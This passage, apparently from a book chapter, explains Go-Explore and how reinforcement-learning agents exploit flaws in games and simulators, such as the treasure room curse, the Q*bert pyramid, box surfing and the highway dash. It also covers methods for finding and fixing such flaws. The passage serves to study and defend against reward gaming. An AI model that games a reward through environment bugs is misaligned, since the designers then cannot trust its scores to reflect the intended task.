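In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple full of keys, locked doors and deadly drops. Points are rare, and random play hardly ever earns any. An agent that has learned to get partway into the temple faces another problem, which *First return, then explore* calls derailment. The agent needs random actions to discover anything, but they can kill it before it gets back to the edge of what it has explored. If 5 per cent of its actions are random, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of taking 100 steps without a random action.

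Go-Explore therefore separates returning from exploring. It sorts similar states of the game into groups called cells and keeps an archive with one entry per cell. Each entry holds a saved emulator state, the sequence of actions that led there and the score so far. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited.
2. Return to it by loading the saved state.
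3. Take 100 random actions. Each action has a 95 per cent chance of simply repeating the one before.
4. Work out the cell of every state along the way. Add new cells to the archive. If a cell is already there, replace its entry when the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

Each action lasts four frames, so one burst of exploration takes just under seven seconds of game time. Independent random joystick moves mostly cancel out, but repeating actions typically keeps the player doing the same thing for more than a second, long enough to cross a platform.

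The definition of a cell largely determines what the search can find. If every frame had its own cell, the archive would fill up with near-duplicates. If all frames shared one cell, nothing would ever count as new. The simplest version of Go-Explore shrinks the screen to a small, coarse grey image and treats identical images as one cell. In *First return, then explore*, the program adjusts the width, height and number of grey shades as it goes. It tries candidate settings on a sample of recent frames and scores each setting by

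H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that the setting produces, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, from 0 to 1. With a target of 1,000, a setting that produces 1,000 equally full cells scores 1, and one that produces 4,000 scores a half. A setting that puts nearly every frame in the same cell scores close to zero.

Another version of Go-Explore uses domain knowledge. In Montezuma's Revenge, it defines each cell by the level, the room, the player's rough position and the keys the player holds.

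The usual weight for choosing a cell is

W = 1 / √(C + 1)

where C is the number of bursts of exploration that have passed through the cell. After three such visits the weight has halved, and after 99 it is a tenth of what it was. For Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge, the program also adds a small bonus for cells with unexplored neighbours. The cell with the most keys at each location gets a much larger bonus of 1, which equals the highest value that W can take. The program then multiplies the total by 0.1 for each level that the cell lies below the highest level reached so far, so most of the search stays near the deepest point.

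### From a recording to a policy

The exploration phase produces a list of joystick actions. In a game without randomness, replaying the list gives the same score every time, but a single delayed action can make all the later ones fail. Go-Explore's second phase, robustification, trains a neural network to get the same result when the game includes randomness.

This phase uses the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen published in 2018. Training starts the agent near the end of the recording, perhaps only one jump from the next reward. When the agent scores as much from there as the recording did, its starting point moves a little earlier, and this repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. The agent is always learning a short stretch of the game that leads into one it has already mastered. Each starting point is a saved state, so this phase also relies on restoring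 states.

In *First return, then explore*, each policy learned from ten recordings made by separate exploration runs, with sticky actions switched on. The policies often did better than the recordings. In Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, the exploration phase averaged 24,758 points and the policies 43,791. One reason is that a policy can follow the best of its ten recordings and still learn from the rest.

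The researchers also guarded against selection bias, which makes the best measured score too high. They picked the best saved version of each network on 100 test episodes, then tested it on 1,000 new ones and reported only the second result.

### What restoring states saves

Ecoffet and colleagues estimate that loading saved states, instead of replaying the actions that led to them, cut the number of simulated steps by a factor of at least ten. The reduction is larger for cells deeper in the game. If a cell lies 900 actions from the start, the program must replay 900 actions for every 100 actions of exploration. Loading the state removes the replay, so the program simulates a tenth as many actions. For a cell 3,000 actions from the start, it simulates about one thirty-first as many.

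Loading a saved state also always succeeds, whereas an agent that relies on a policy to return to a cell may die on the way, and this happens more often for deeper cells.

*First return, then explore* also applies the technique to a simulated robot arm in MuJoCo. The arm has to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it gets no reward until the object is there. A standard learning algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves within 20 million frames, and 99 per cent of its robustification runs produced a reliable policy. Some of the solutions it found involved throwing the object. The simulator advanced in steps of a thousandth of a second, a tenth the length of the half-cheetah's, which leaves less room for collision errors. The researchers tested the policies only in simulation, so nobody knows whether every throw would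 work on a real arm.

### The dispute over the 2018 announcement

Ecoffet and colleagues announced Go-Explore in a November 2018 post, before releasing a paper. They wrote that, even without domain knowledge, it scored over 35,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than three times the previous best.

The next day, Alex Irpan (2018) objected in a blog post that the previous best score came from an agent that had played with sticky actions, while Go-Explore's scores came from games without them. He thought the team could easily fix this by retraining the policies with sticky actions and reporting the new scores. The team did so, and the policies averaged 33,836 without domain knowledge and 281,264 with it. The first average is close to the original score, so the lack of randomness at test time had not contributed much to that score.

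Irpan objected more to the training. To discover new states, Go-Explore needs a game that is either fully deterministic or able to start from any chosen state, and its backward algorithm also needs to start from chosen states. The Register (2018) reported a blunter objection, that the method works because the game is deterministic. Testing with sticky actions doesn't answer this, because the exploration phase still runs without them.

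In reply, the team distinguished two kinds of problem. In the first, the agent must handle randomness once it is in use, but its designers can train it however they like, as when they develop a controller in a simulator and then install it on a robot. In the second, randomness is also present throughout training, as it is for a robot that learns everything in the physical world. Go-Explore with state restoration addresses only the first kind. The team argued that this kind matters because most reinforcement learning already happens in simulators, and a program can save and reload any simulator's state.

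Nobody needs a machine that plays Montezuma's Revenge, so the game stands in for some harder problem. Refusing to load states would be a pointless handicap if that problem comes with a good simulator, but without one, a score obtained by loading states is little evidence of how the method would do. Irpan's objection therefore seems right about the comparison with earlier algorithms, which had to find their own way back to every room. It is a weaker objection to the finished policies, which play from the beginning and never load a state.

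The team later applied the same standard to Agent57, a rival program that also beat average human scores on all the standard Atari games. *First return, then explore* leaves Agent57 out of its main comparison because Agent57's evaluation didn't use sticky actions.

### A version that finds its own way back

The same paper also tests how well Go-Explore works without restoring saved states. In policy-based Go-Explore, the agent has to walk back to the chosen cell, with sticky actions on throughout training. A distant cell is too hard a target to learn from, so the program gives the network a series of nearby ones, taken from the best route it has recorded. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches along the route and 3 for the last. It then explores, taking random actions half the time and using its policy to pursue new targets the other half. Exploring with the policy discovered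 about four times as many cells as random actions, because an agent that has learned to cross one kind of obstacle can cross similar ones.

The table gives average scores under sticky actions, except for the human row.

| Player | Loads saved states in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | No | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 |
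| Go-Explore, domain knowledge | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore, domain knowledge | No | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The policy-based version, which loaded no saved states, scored eight times as much as the best earlier algorithm on Montezuma's Revenge. This is good evidence that keeping an archive and returning before exploring help even without loading states, although domain knowledge presumably helped too.

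The version that loads states still scored 18 times higher on Montezuma's Revenge and five times higher on Pitfall, but loading states doesn't account for all of that gap. That version used about 20 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge, counting the ten exploration runs behind each policy, against 12 billion for the policy-based one. The policy-based agents also had only one life per episode in that game, a limit related to another bug, and their scores were still rising when training stopped.

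### The busy highway

State restoration can also lead the search to a solution that no policy could carry out. *First return, then explore* illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a busy highway. The traffic varies each time but is always heavy, so the robot cannot safely walk across. An overpass is some distance away.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the road has six lanes and a burst of random movement gets the robot across the next lane once in 50 tries. Go-Explore saves its position after each lane, so it needs only about 300 tries to cross all six. The cars behave identically every time it reloads, so a dash between two of them that worked once by luck will work every time the robot repeats it.

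The program has now reached a cell on the far side. It may already have a route to the same cell by the overpass, which would work every time, but the route across the road is shorter, so it replaces the overpass route in the archive. Robustification then starts from a recording of a robot running through traffic. If the best possible policy crosses each lane safely 70 per cent of the time, it survives all six lanes only 12 per cent of the time.

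The agent may not learn to use the overpass during robustification either. The backward algorithm first starts the agent on the far side of the road and then moves the starting point back lane by lane, so the agent starts in traffic for most of its training. It can take the overpass only once the starting point reaches the near side, and even then nothing in the recording leads towards it.

The traffic simulator in this story has no bug. Each pattern of cars is realistic, and the robot really does get across. The problem is that the researchers switched the randomness off and let one frozen pattern stand for all traffic. The designer's task is to cross in any traffic, so the frozen environment is flawed for that task, and the robot's dash across the road exploits the flaw.

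The paper proposes several remedies. A policy-based agent is much less likely to fall into this trap, because it has to cross each lane again in new traffic before exploring the next. It can also record how often it gets back to each cell, and keep the old route until the new one has proved reliable. A program that loads saved states could run the whole exploration phase many times with different traffic and compare the routes. Two routes that pass through the same cells in the same order would count as one solution, so a dash that worked in only one run would stand out.

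The researchers didn't test any of these remedies because the problem had not been a major obstacle in their games. That is plausible for Montezuma's Revenge, where hazards move in regular patterns that a policy can learn to time. The same assumption would be riskier for a simulator with crowds or real traffic.

### The treasure room curse

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems worth 1,000 points each for a short time before the game moves on to the next level. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that stops the game from moving on. The player stays in the room, gems keep appearing, and the score can rise for as long as the episode lasts. Ecoffet and colleagues call this bug the "treasure room curse".

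By the author's rules, the treasure-room bug is as clear a flaw as the blinking pyramid in Q*bert. In both games, a level fails to end and keeps awarding points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept the Q*bert scores, but Ecoffet and colleagues treated the treasure-room scores as inflated and removed them.

In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level (89 per cent), the highest-scoring trajectory used the bug. Researchers have rarely reported how often a search exploits a particular flaw.

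The archive helps to explain why the rate was so high. An ordinary agent that stumbles on the sequence once has to learn to repeat it. Go-Explore instead saves the game state with the curse already in effect. Whenever it loads that state, random movement may pick up another gem, and the longer, higher-scoring route then replaces the old entry for the same cell. The next round of exploration starts from the higher-scoring state, so the score can keep rising even if the program never triggers the bug again.

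Before choosing the best trajectory from each run, the team filtered out those that had triggered the bug. Without the filter, robustification would have received 51 trajectories in which the agent had stopped exploring the temple. Such a filter works only if somebody already knows about the bug, and it can't restore a bug-free route that has already been replaced in the archive by one that triggered the bug.

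The version with domain knowledge didn't need the filter. Its cells included the level number, and the researchers preferred trajectories that had reached a higher level to those with more points. A player under the curse never leaves the level, so any trajectory that reaches the next level ranks above that player's, whatever the score. The rule for choosing cells also favors higher levels, because a cell in the first level's treasure room gets a tenth of the weight once the search has reached level 2.

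This solution is neater than the filter because it doesn't refer to the bug. It defines the task better, as getting through the temple and not only collecting points. But it is incomplete, because no trajectory is more advanced than a cursed one at the highest level a run reaches, and ties go to the trajectory with the higher score.

*First return, then explore* reports another bug that leaves the player stuck at the same place. In the Arcade Learning Environment's version of the game, a player on the last life cannot advance to the next level, which the paper says doesn't happen in the original. This can't be the same bug as the curse, because the players who triggered the curse had all their lives left. Episodes in those earlier experiments ended at the first death.

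The second bug was discovered because the policy-based agents had learned to die on purpose, to get past a hazard or return to a room's entrance more quickly. Many agents therefore reached the treasure room on their last life and got no further. The bug lowers scores, and it became visible only because the agents could reach the end of the level but still failed to pass it. To avoid the bug, the team ended those agents' episodes at the first death.

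### Would robustification have removed the bug?

There are good reasons to think the filter was necessary, but Ecoffet and colleagues' results can't confirm it because they removed the trajectories that triggered the bug before adding sticky actions. The case against the filter is that the exploration phase finds fragile sequences, and sticky actions would disrupt a glitch that depends on exact timing.

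The backward algorithm would start the agent near the end of the recording, with the curse already in effect. There the agent only has to walk around and pick up gems, which is easy under any amount of randomness. The agent would have to trigger the bug itself only once the starting point had moved back past the sequence that causes it, and by then it would have learned that staying in the room earns a very high reward.

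Whether the agent then learned the trigger would depend on how precise the timing has to be. *First return, then explore* lists a threshold of 0.1 for moving the starting point, apparently meaning that the agent has to match the recording in a tenth of its attempts. Under sticky actions, a trigger with eight exactly timed changes of action would just reach the threshold, working 10 per cent of the time (0.75⁸), while one with nine would work only 7.5 per cent of the time. If the game tolerates a few frames' delay, a much longer sequence could reach the threshold.

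A failed attempt would also do the agent little harm. If it gets the sequence wrong, the game presumably moves on to the next level, as it would have anyway. Even an agent that succeeds only one time in ten therefore has a strong incentive to keep trying.

Robustification therefore removes unreliable solutions, whether or not they use a bug. It would reject the dash across the highway, which involves no bug, and could easily accept the curse.

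### Scores that stop just short of a million

The researchers had to fix one more bug before they could measure their best agents. As in Asterix, the score in Montezuma's Revenge resets to zero at a million, which the Arcade Learning Environment treats as a huge loss. No earlier agent had come near a million points, so the bug hadn't affected their scores. After the fix, Go-Explore's policies with domain knowledge averaged 1.7 million points. When the team also removed the time limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million after the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

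Other games in the paper appear to have a similar ceiling. The exploration phase averaged between 996,000 and a million points in eight of the 55 games, including 999,990 in Frostbite and 999,999 in Video Pinball. The program probably collected as many points as the score counter could hold, and any route that exceeded the limit probably appeared to score very low. Eight unrelated games are unlikely to all run out of points near the same total.

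One of the eight is Q*bert, with an average score of 999,975 over five runs. Each run must have come within about 125 points of a million, while the best earlier algorithm on the paper's list scored 26,172. The paper doesn't explain how the runs scored so high. Completing pyramids normally earns 3,625 points in the first round, and at that rate a player would need about 276 rounds, at 24 seconds each, to reach a million within the time limit. Using the blinking pyramid would take about a quarter of the time allowed, and baiting Coily is another possibility. Someone would have to watch the recordings to find out, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring route to every cell seems likely to have found at least one of the two.

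### An earlier search from saved states

Before Go-Explore, Tom Murphy described a program that played Nintendo Entertainment System games in an emulator by loading saved states. His 2013 paper was titled *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel*, where "time travel" means restoring a saved state.

Murphy's program derived its own measure of progress from a recording of a person playing. It looked for locations in the console's memory whose values tended to go up, such as the level number or Mario's position along the course, and counted increases in those values as progress. To choose its next inputs, it saved the state, tried several continuations, reloading the state after each one, and kept the continuation that made the most progress.

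Go-Explore differs from Murphy's program mainly in its archive, which keeps thousands of alternative starting points, including ones that look unpromising. Murphy's program searched a short way ahead from its current state, so it could get stuck when progress required a detour. It also had no second phase, so it produced input sequences for a deterministic emulator rather than a policy that could cope with a late button press.

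The program is best known for how it played Tetris. It stacked the blocks badly, and when the next one was about to end the game, it paused the game indefinitely. Every other continuation it could try led to a loss. Pausing breaks none of the game's rules and involves no emulator fault, so the program departed only from the task its designer intended. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the bug is in the game itself.

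### Later versions of Go-Explore

Later work has concentrated on removing Go-Explore's need for hand-made rules. Gallouédec and Dellandréa, in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022), point out that the method can fail completely if the cells are not informative enough. They replace the cells with a representation of the game that a neural network learns. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, instead of hand-made rules to choose which states to save, which to return to and which actions to try there.

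These changes probably also affect which bugs the search finds. If a glitch garbles the screen without moving the player, a search that uses cells based on shrunken screens would treat the garbled picture as new and save it. A search that uses cells based on the player's position would treat it like any other moment in the same spot. A foundation model might select the garbled screen as interesting because it looks wrong, or ignore it because it doesn't look like progress.

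## Testing and hardening an environment

Go-Explore found the treasure-room bug by accident. Game studios now run similar searches on purpose to find bugs, such as holes in the floor, before their customers do, because human testers can visit only part of a large game. The same searches can check a training environment before anyone trains an agent in it. But finding odd behaviour this way is easier than explaining it, and someone still has to decide which behaviours are bugs and what to do about them.

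### Exploring a game to find its bugs

At the games company Electronic Arts, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 320 agents on a test map 500 metres square, with walls to climb, lifts and long series of jumps. The agents got nothing for playing well. The program kept a list of the places that any of them had visited, at least 5 metres apart, and paid

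0.5 × (1 − N/500)

for reaching a place that agents had visited N times. A new place was worth about 0.5, and the reward fell to zero after 500 visits. Each episode lasted a minute of game time. The next one started from a place on the list, usually one with few visits.

The agents covered about 90 per cent of the map in 24 hours. They found the bugs the team had planted, including a piece of wall players could walk through and several spots where players would get stuck. They also found at least three problems that nobody had planted. One corner sloped just enough for a player to climb it and skip the lift. Agents got trapped in a gap between two platforms. Elsewhere, they wedged themselves between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

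Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, adapted Go-Explore to game testing. Their program takes 128 random steps from each saved position it chooses. It skips robustification, because a tester only needs to know that players can reach a place. On a map 100 metres square, the search took about half an hour and consistently found both planted bugs: a boundary wall that the agent could get on top of and fall off, and a solid block that it could enter. With 16 agents exploring in parallel, it covered a city 1.5 kilometres square in ten hours on one machine.

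Results for random play differed between the two studies. Gordillo and colleagues' random agents, which restarted from saved places in the same way, reached only the easy parts of the map. On Lu and colleagues' city map, random actions eventually did better than a curiosity method with the same choice of restarting points, although curiosity was faster at first. The spacing of the saved places may partly explain the difference. Lu and colleagues saved a position every metre, while Gordillo and colleagues saved one every 5 metres, so their agents had to get much further by luck before they could save their progress. The maps and the curiosity rewards also differed, so neither result shows which method a tester should use.

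Studios seem to use trained exploring agents selectively. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Electronic Arts used reinforcement learning for difficult navigation in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space and kept scripted bots for other behaviour.

### A rule for recognising a bug

When an exploring agent falls through a floor, the program records the new position and keeps running. To catch such bugs automatically, someone has to write a rule that floors are solid, in a form that software can check against millions of recorded positions. Software testers call such a rule an oracle.

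Gordillo and colleagues drew a boundary around the playable area and recorded any trajectory that crossed it at a new place. To find traps, they counted how many episodes ended at each spot. Agents that can roam freely run out of time all over the map, so a spot where unusually many episodes end is probably one that players can't leave.

Lu and colleagues compared their agents' positions with the navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces that a game's own characters use to find their way. They treated a position more than 3 metres from the mesh as unexpected. A part of the mesh that no agent reached might be blocked. Gordillo and colleagues had avoided navigation meshes because a mesh leaves out places that a human player can get to, so an agent confined to it would miss bugs there. Lu and colleagues solved this problem by letting their agents move freely and using the mesh only for comparison.

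Rules based on map boundaries or meshes only detect invalid locations. They won't detect a shop in the middle of the map that buys swords for more than it sells them.

For other kinds of bug, testers have written detection rules based on past bugs. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to write four such rules, called oracles. Their testing program, Wuji, then found three previously unknown bugs, which the games' developers later confirmed.

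In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model tester called TITAN three main rules for recognizing bugs. A crash is always a bug. A task probably contains a bug if TITAN makes no progress after repeated attempts and changes of plan. An action that takes much longer than usual, such as ten seconds instead of one, may indicate a bug.

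On 20 tasks from two online role-playing games, TITAN detected 82 per cent of the known bugs, compared with about 45 per cent for the TITAN team's own version of Wuji and about 18 per cent for professional testers. These percentages match nine, five and two bugs out of eleven, so the sample is very small. The professionals completed every task but saw only 27 per cent of the recorded game states in one game and 41 per cent in the other, while TITAN saw more than 70 per cent in both. People who know how to finish a task tend to take the direct route, which the designers have probably already checked for bugs.

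Rules like TITAN's would have caught some of the exploits in earlier sections. The crash rule would catch the five-in-a-row program that made its opponents run out of memory. The progress rule would flag the treasure-room curse if progress meant reaching new levels, but not if it meant scoring points. Box surfing would pass all three rules because it doesn't crash or stall the game.

A rule also has to avoid flagging normal behaviour. TITAN's false alarm rate was 30 per cent, and Wang and colleagues note that tighter time limits catch more bugs but raise more false alarms. The number of false alarms grows with the amount of exploration. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* mentions a classifier for faulty textures that wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of normal images. At that rate, a million normal frames would produce 67,000 false alarms.

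A language model can compare the game with its own expectations instead of following fixed rules. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) at Riot Games had several models play an unpublished role-playing game. When something seemed wrong, the model had to report what it had expected and what it saw. The researchers prepared 48 quests, each with a normal version and a version containing a planted bug. The bugs included misleading directions, quest items that a player could destroy, and an object that dropped 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. A second language model then checked the reports against the game's code and a list of the planted bugs.

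The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs (64.6 per cent). Astra also reported 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and the checker rejected none of its reports. As a rough estimate, if Astra found the same share of the unplanted bugs, there were about 17 in all (11 / 0.646) and it missed about six. That could be too low, because bugs nobody thought of may be harder to recognise, or too high, because an unplanted bug could turn up in many quests, whereas each planted bug was in only one. Maniar and Banatt make no such estimate and say that the complete set of unintended defects is unknown.

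Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. The same bias can make a list of rules drawn from known exploits look complete.

### Rewarding coverage or rewarding score

A coverage reward limits how much an agent can earn in one place. Under Gordillo and colleagues' formula, all visits to a place together earn at most about 125, so agents gain by moving on, whether or not the place is useful in the game. This works well for finding holes and traps but poorly for finding the treasure-room curse, because a player collecting endless gems stays in a room that the program has already counted.

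A score reward has the opposite bias. It gives an agent no reason to go off the edge of the map unless there are points there, but it leads the agent back to anything that keeps giving points.

Electronic Arts has also tested a game this way. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to score as a forward against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice-hockey game NHL 26. The agent acted only on every fifth frame, and the program smoothed its stick movements, so that a person could copy the tricks it found. Twenty independent training runs produced only two tricks, a snapshot from the left of the goal in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven.

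A tester wants to find every trick, so the team trained agents one after another and withdrew the reward for goals that resembled an earlier agent's. A goal counted as similar if it came from the same type of shot, taken within 2 metres of the earlier agent's average shooting position. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC and produced both of the original tricks and eight more. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the tricks matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

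Some agents learned to score without shooting. The testing program recorded a position only when the agent took a shot, so at first it could not rule these goals out for later agents. Fuchs and colleagues say that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. Their method also can't tell an exploit from a good move, so someone who knows the game has to review the list of goals and decide which ones the designers would accept.

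Finding many bugs requires rewarding agents for both winning and exploring. Zheng and colleagues balanced the two because a player may have to complete difficult tasks before a bug can appear. The type of exploration also matters. Lu and colleagues' agents covered the navigation mesh fastest when they restarted near unreached parts of it, but they discovered far more positions overall when they restarted from rarely visited places. A search aimed at where players should go will probably find blocked paths, while an undirected search is more likely to leave the map.

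Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* suggests using the search to test a robot's control software. A second agent would choose the objects on a conveyor belt and the belt's speed, and its reward would be the negative of the robot's. The proposal comes without results, though its writer later heard from a couple of companies already doing this. The second agent could also exploit the simulator. If the physics engine handles some odd shape badly, the agent may keep choosing that shape and make a working controller look faulty.

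### Repairing the environment

The most thorough safeguard is to correct the code that causes a flaw, but this requires knowing the cause, and it is easy to repair the symptom instead. When a physics engine launched agents that got stuck in a gap in the map, Gordillo and colleagues stopped the launches by closing the gap. They left the contact calculation unchanged, so the engine could presumably launch agents from another narrow gap. In an Atari game, correcting the code also makes new scores incomparable with old ones.

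It can be hard to confirm that a repair has worked. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a second search may miss the exploit by chance. They ran two series of ten rounds on the same version of the game, and each series found a trick that the other missed. Replaying the old policy is also unreliable, because it depends so closely on the goalkeeper's exact behaviour that a small change can make it fail without removing the weakness. They conclude that a person still has to imitate the trick by hand to test the repair.

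A more flexible recording might do part of this work. Maniar and Banatt had a language model convert a successful playthrough into a script that checks the state of the game before each action and can choose another way to reach the same subgoal. One such script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes without calling a language model. Early versions failed when they relied on the recorded coordinates of moving characters. The researchers made these scripts to confirm that quests still work, but a tester could write one to confirm that an exploit no longer works.

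Smaller time steps deal with errors that come from advancing the physics in jumps, such as the energy that Sims's swimmers gained by twitching. They reduce those errors without abolishing them. With the explicit Euler method, the energy of a weight on a spring grows in one second by a factor of roughly

e^(ω²Δt)

as long as the steps are short compared with the swing. To keep the growth below 1 per cent, ω²Δt has to stay below 0.01. A movement with ω = 10 would need 10,000 steps a second, and one with ω = 40 would need 160,000. A better integration method is usually cheaper, as is a limit on how fast the joints can move. No time step will correct an overflow, a missing force or a badly chosen reward.

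Replaying a finished policy with shorter time steps, the test suggested for the half-cheetah, takes less compute than training with them. A collapse in the score doesn't prove an exploit, though, because the policy may have relied on the long time step only for balance.

### Adding randomness

Sticky actions disrupt exploits that need exact timing. They have no effect on an exploit that consists of holding the joystick in one direction, because the repeated action is the same as the new one. They are also ineffective when the agent loses little by trying again. The earlier exploit with ten exactly timed changes of action works only 5.6 per cent of the time, but an agent that can try it 20 times in an episode will succeed at least once in 69 per cent of episodes. A policy that takes the screen as input can also learn to correct for a late action.

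Domain randomisation works against an exploit that depends on one particular value, such as a bounce that occurs only at a certain stiffness, but not against a flaw that every version shares. The hide-and-seek environment randomised its walls and rooms, but the seekers still learned to surf on boxes because every layout lacked the opposite reaction force.

Randomisation can add errors for a policy to exploit. Suppose a simulator uses the Euler method with a time step of 0.01 seconds, and a limb swings on a springy joint with an angular frequency ω of 20 radians per second. The method's error makes the limb's energy grow 50-fold in a second. For a weight on a spring, ω² is the stiffness divided by the mass, so if the program halves the limb's mass, ω² doubles and the energy grows about 2,200-fold. A policy that responds to how its limb moves could twitch to exploit this energy in episodes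 with a light limb and walk normally in the others. The designer can avoid this by choosing a time step that is safe for the lightest and stiffest robot in the range.

### Checking the physics

A second simulator can expose only the errors that the two set-ups don't share. For example, if someone moved hide-and-seek to another physics engine but kept the agents' movement action, the seekers could still surf on boxes.

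Physical-plausibility checks need only one simulator. For a walking robot, a program can calculate

unexplained energy = change in the robot's energy − work done by its motors

at every step, counting the energy of height as well as of movement. On fixed ground, friction and impacts can only make this number negative. If it is positive by more than a small tolerance, the simulator has created energy.

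The check should cover whole episodes as well as single steps, because a gain of 1 per cent per step would pass a 2 per cent limit but still build up. Similar limits can apply to how deeply bodies overlap and how fast they move.

A momentum check on hide-and-seek would have raised an alarm whenever an agent took a step, long before any agent learned to surf on a box. But the designers would probably have judged this a harmless shortcut in the simulation and switched the alarm off. Such checks are also of little use in the many video games that break physical laws on purpose, for example by letting a player jump again in mid-air.

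### Checking scores and recordings

The simplest check is to flag scores that seem too high. This would have caught the Q*bert bug, Feldt's aircraft brakes and the cartwheeling half-cheetah. The threshold is hard to set because training is meant to beat earlier scores. A limit based on the task itself, such as the top speed that a robot's motors allow, helps. In games, the rate of scoring can be more revealing than the total. Q*bert's blinking pyramid gave about 36,000 points a minute, ten times what a player gets for completing the first pyramid.

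Score alarms miss exploits that raise the score only slightly. Discarding every run that crosses the alarm's limit can also distort the search by favouring exploits that stay just below it.

A person watching a recording can notice a problem that no rule covers. For example, a seeker gliding across the floor on a box looks wrong immediately. But watching takes too long to be thorough, because a million one-minute episodes would take almost two years to watch without a break. Baker and colleagues expect that judging agents by eye will become impractical as environments grow.

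Someone would have to watch about 300 random recordings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes. The ten highest-scoring episodes might show it immediately if it is an exploit, but they won't show a flaw that lowers scores, so it is worth watching both random and high-scoring episodes. Gordillo and colleagues made watching more efficient by saving only trajectories that crossed a boundary at a place significantly different from earlier crossings.

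Filtering trajectories before training, as Go-Explore's team did with the treasure-room bug, needs a precise description of the exploit. Fuchs and colleagues' rule for withdrawing rewards is a similar filter, and it missed some cases. One agent learned to shoot from two spots, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were taken from more than 2 metres away from the average position, so later agents could still earn a reward for copying those shots.

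### Safeguards by type of flaw

The table matches each type of flaw with suitable repairs and checks. The last column lists safeguards that would probably give false reassurance.

| Type of flaw | Example | Repair | Useful checks | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the game's own code | Blinking pyramid in Q*bert | Correct the game, or end the episode when it occurs | Score alarm, recordings | A faithful second emulator, physics checks |
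| Emulator differs from the machine | An emulated processor that handles an instruction wrongly | Correct the emulator | The same inputs on a real console | Sticky actions, if timing doesn't matter |
| Time step too long | Sims's twitching swimmers | Shorter steps, better integration | Energy check, replay with shorter steps | Random layouts, a second engine with the same weakness |
| Number too large to store | Feldt's aircraft brakes | Larger number format, stop on overflow | Range check, score alarm | Shorter time steps |
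| Missing force in the interface | Box surfing | Apply the opposite force | Momentum check, recordings | Random layouts, a second engine with the same interface |
| Score doesn't match the task | Circling in CoastRunners | Change the score | Recordings, a separate measure of the task | All checks on physics or emulation |
| Randomness switched off | The dash across the busy highway | Search or train with randomness | Many replays with new traffic | A recording of one success |

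Several simple checks from different areas of expertise are probably better than one elaborate check. Two physics tests can easily miss the same bug, which is less likely with a score alarm and an energy check.

### What a million clean episodes prove

Suppose a team runs a million episodes and sees no exploit. As in the earlier formula for discovery, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the p for which this chance equals 5 per cent:

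p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After a million clean episodes, the upper bound on the rate is therefore about three per million.

An exploit that occurs three times per million episodes can still be a problem in a long training run. The seekers in hide-and-seek took 380 million episodes to learn box surfing. In a run of that length, such an exploit would occur about 1,140 times, and the optimiser could amplify it after any of them. To show that the expected number is below one, the team would need 1.14 billion test episodes without an exploit, three times as many as the training run. To show a 95 per cent chance of no occurrence, it would need about 22 billion.

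The calculation is also valid only if the team recognises the exploit whenever it occurs. If its checks catch only half of the occurrences, a million clean episodes limit the rate to six per million. If the checks can't detect that kind of exploit, clean episodes put no limit on its rate.

A more serious problem is that p depends on the policy that played the test episodes. Take an exploit that requires five particular actions in a row in an Atari game. An agent that chooses among 18 actions at random performs the sequence about once in 1.9 million attempts, so a test of a million attempts has a 59 per cent chance of missing the exploit. If training then raises the probability of each of the five actions to one half, for reasons unrelated to the exploit, the agent will perform the sequence about once in 32 attempts.

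If the tested policy never takes one of the five actions, p is zero and every test episode will be clean, but the next policy may take that action often. Test results for the old policy can't put a limit on p for the new one without an assumption about how much the two policies differ. Training changes the policy, and once an exploit has earned a reward, further training tends to make it more common.

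A team can avoid part of this problem by counting training runs instead of episodes. If it trains 20 agents from scratch and none ends up with an exploit, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 14 per cent on the share of runs that would, and this already accounts for policies changing during training. That is a weak limit for so much computation, and it holds only while the incentives stay the same. In Fuchs and colleagues' first 20 runs, no agent settled on any of the eight hockey tricks other than the two favourites. Later agents found those eight as soon as the program stopped rewarding the favourites. A developer who fixed only the two favourites would have changed the incentives in much the same way.

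### Can anyone finish hardening an environment?

There is a case for saying that nobody can. Step by step, it goes as follows:

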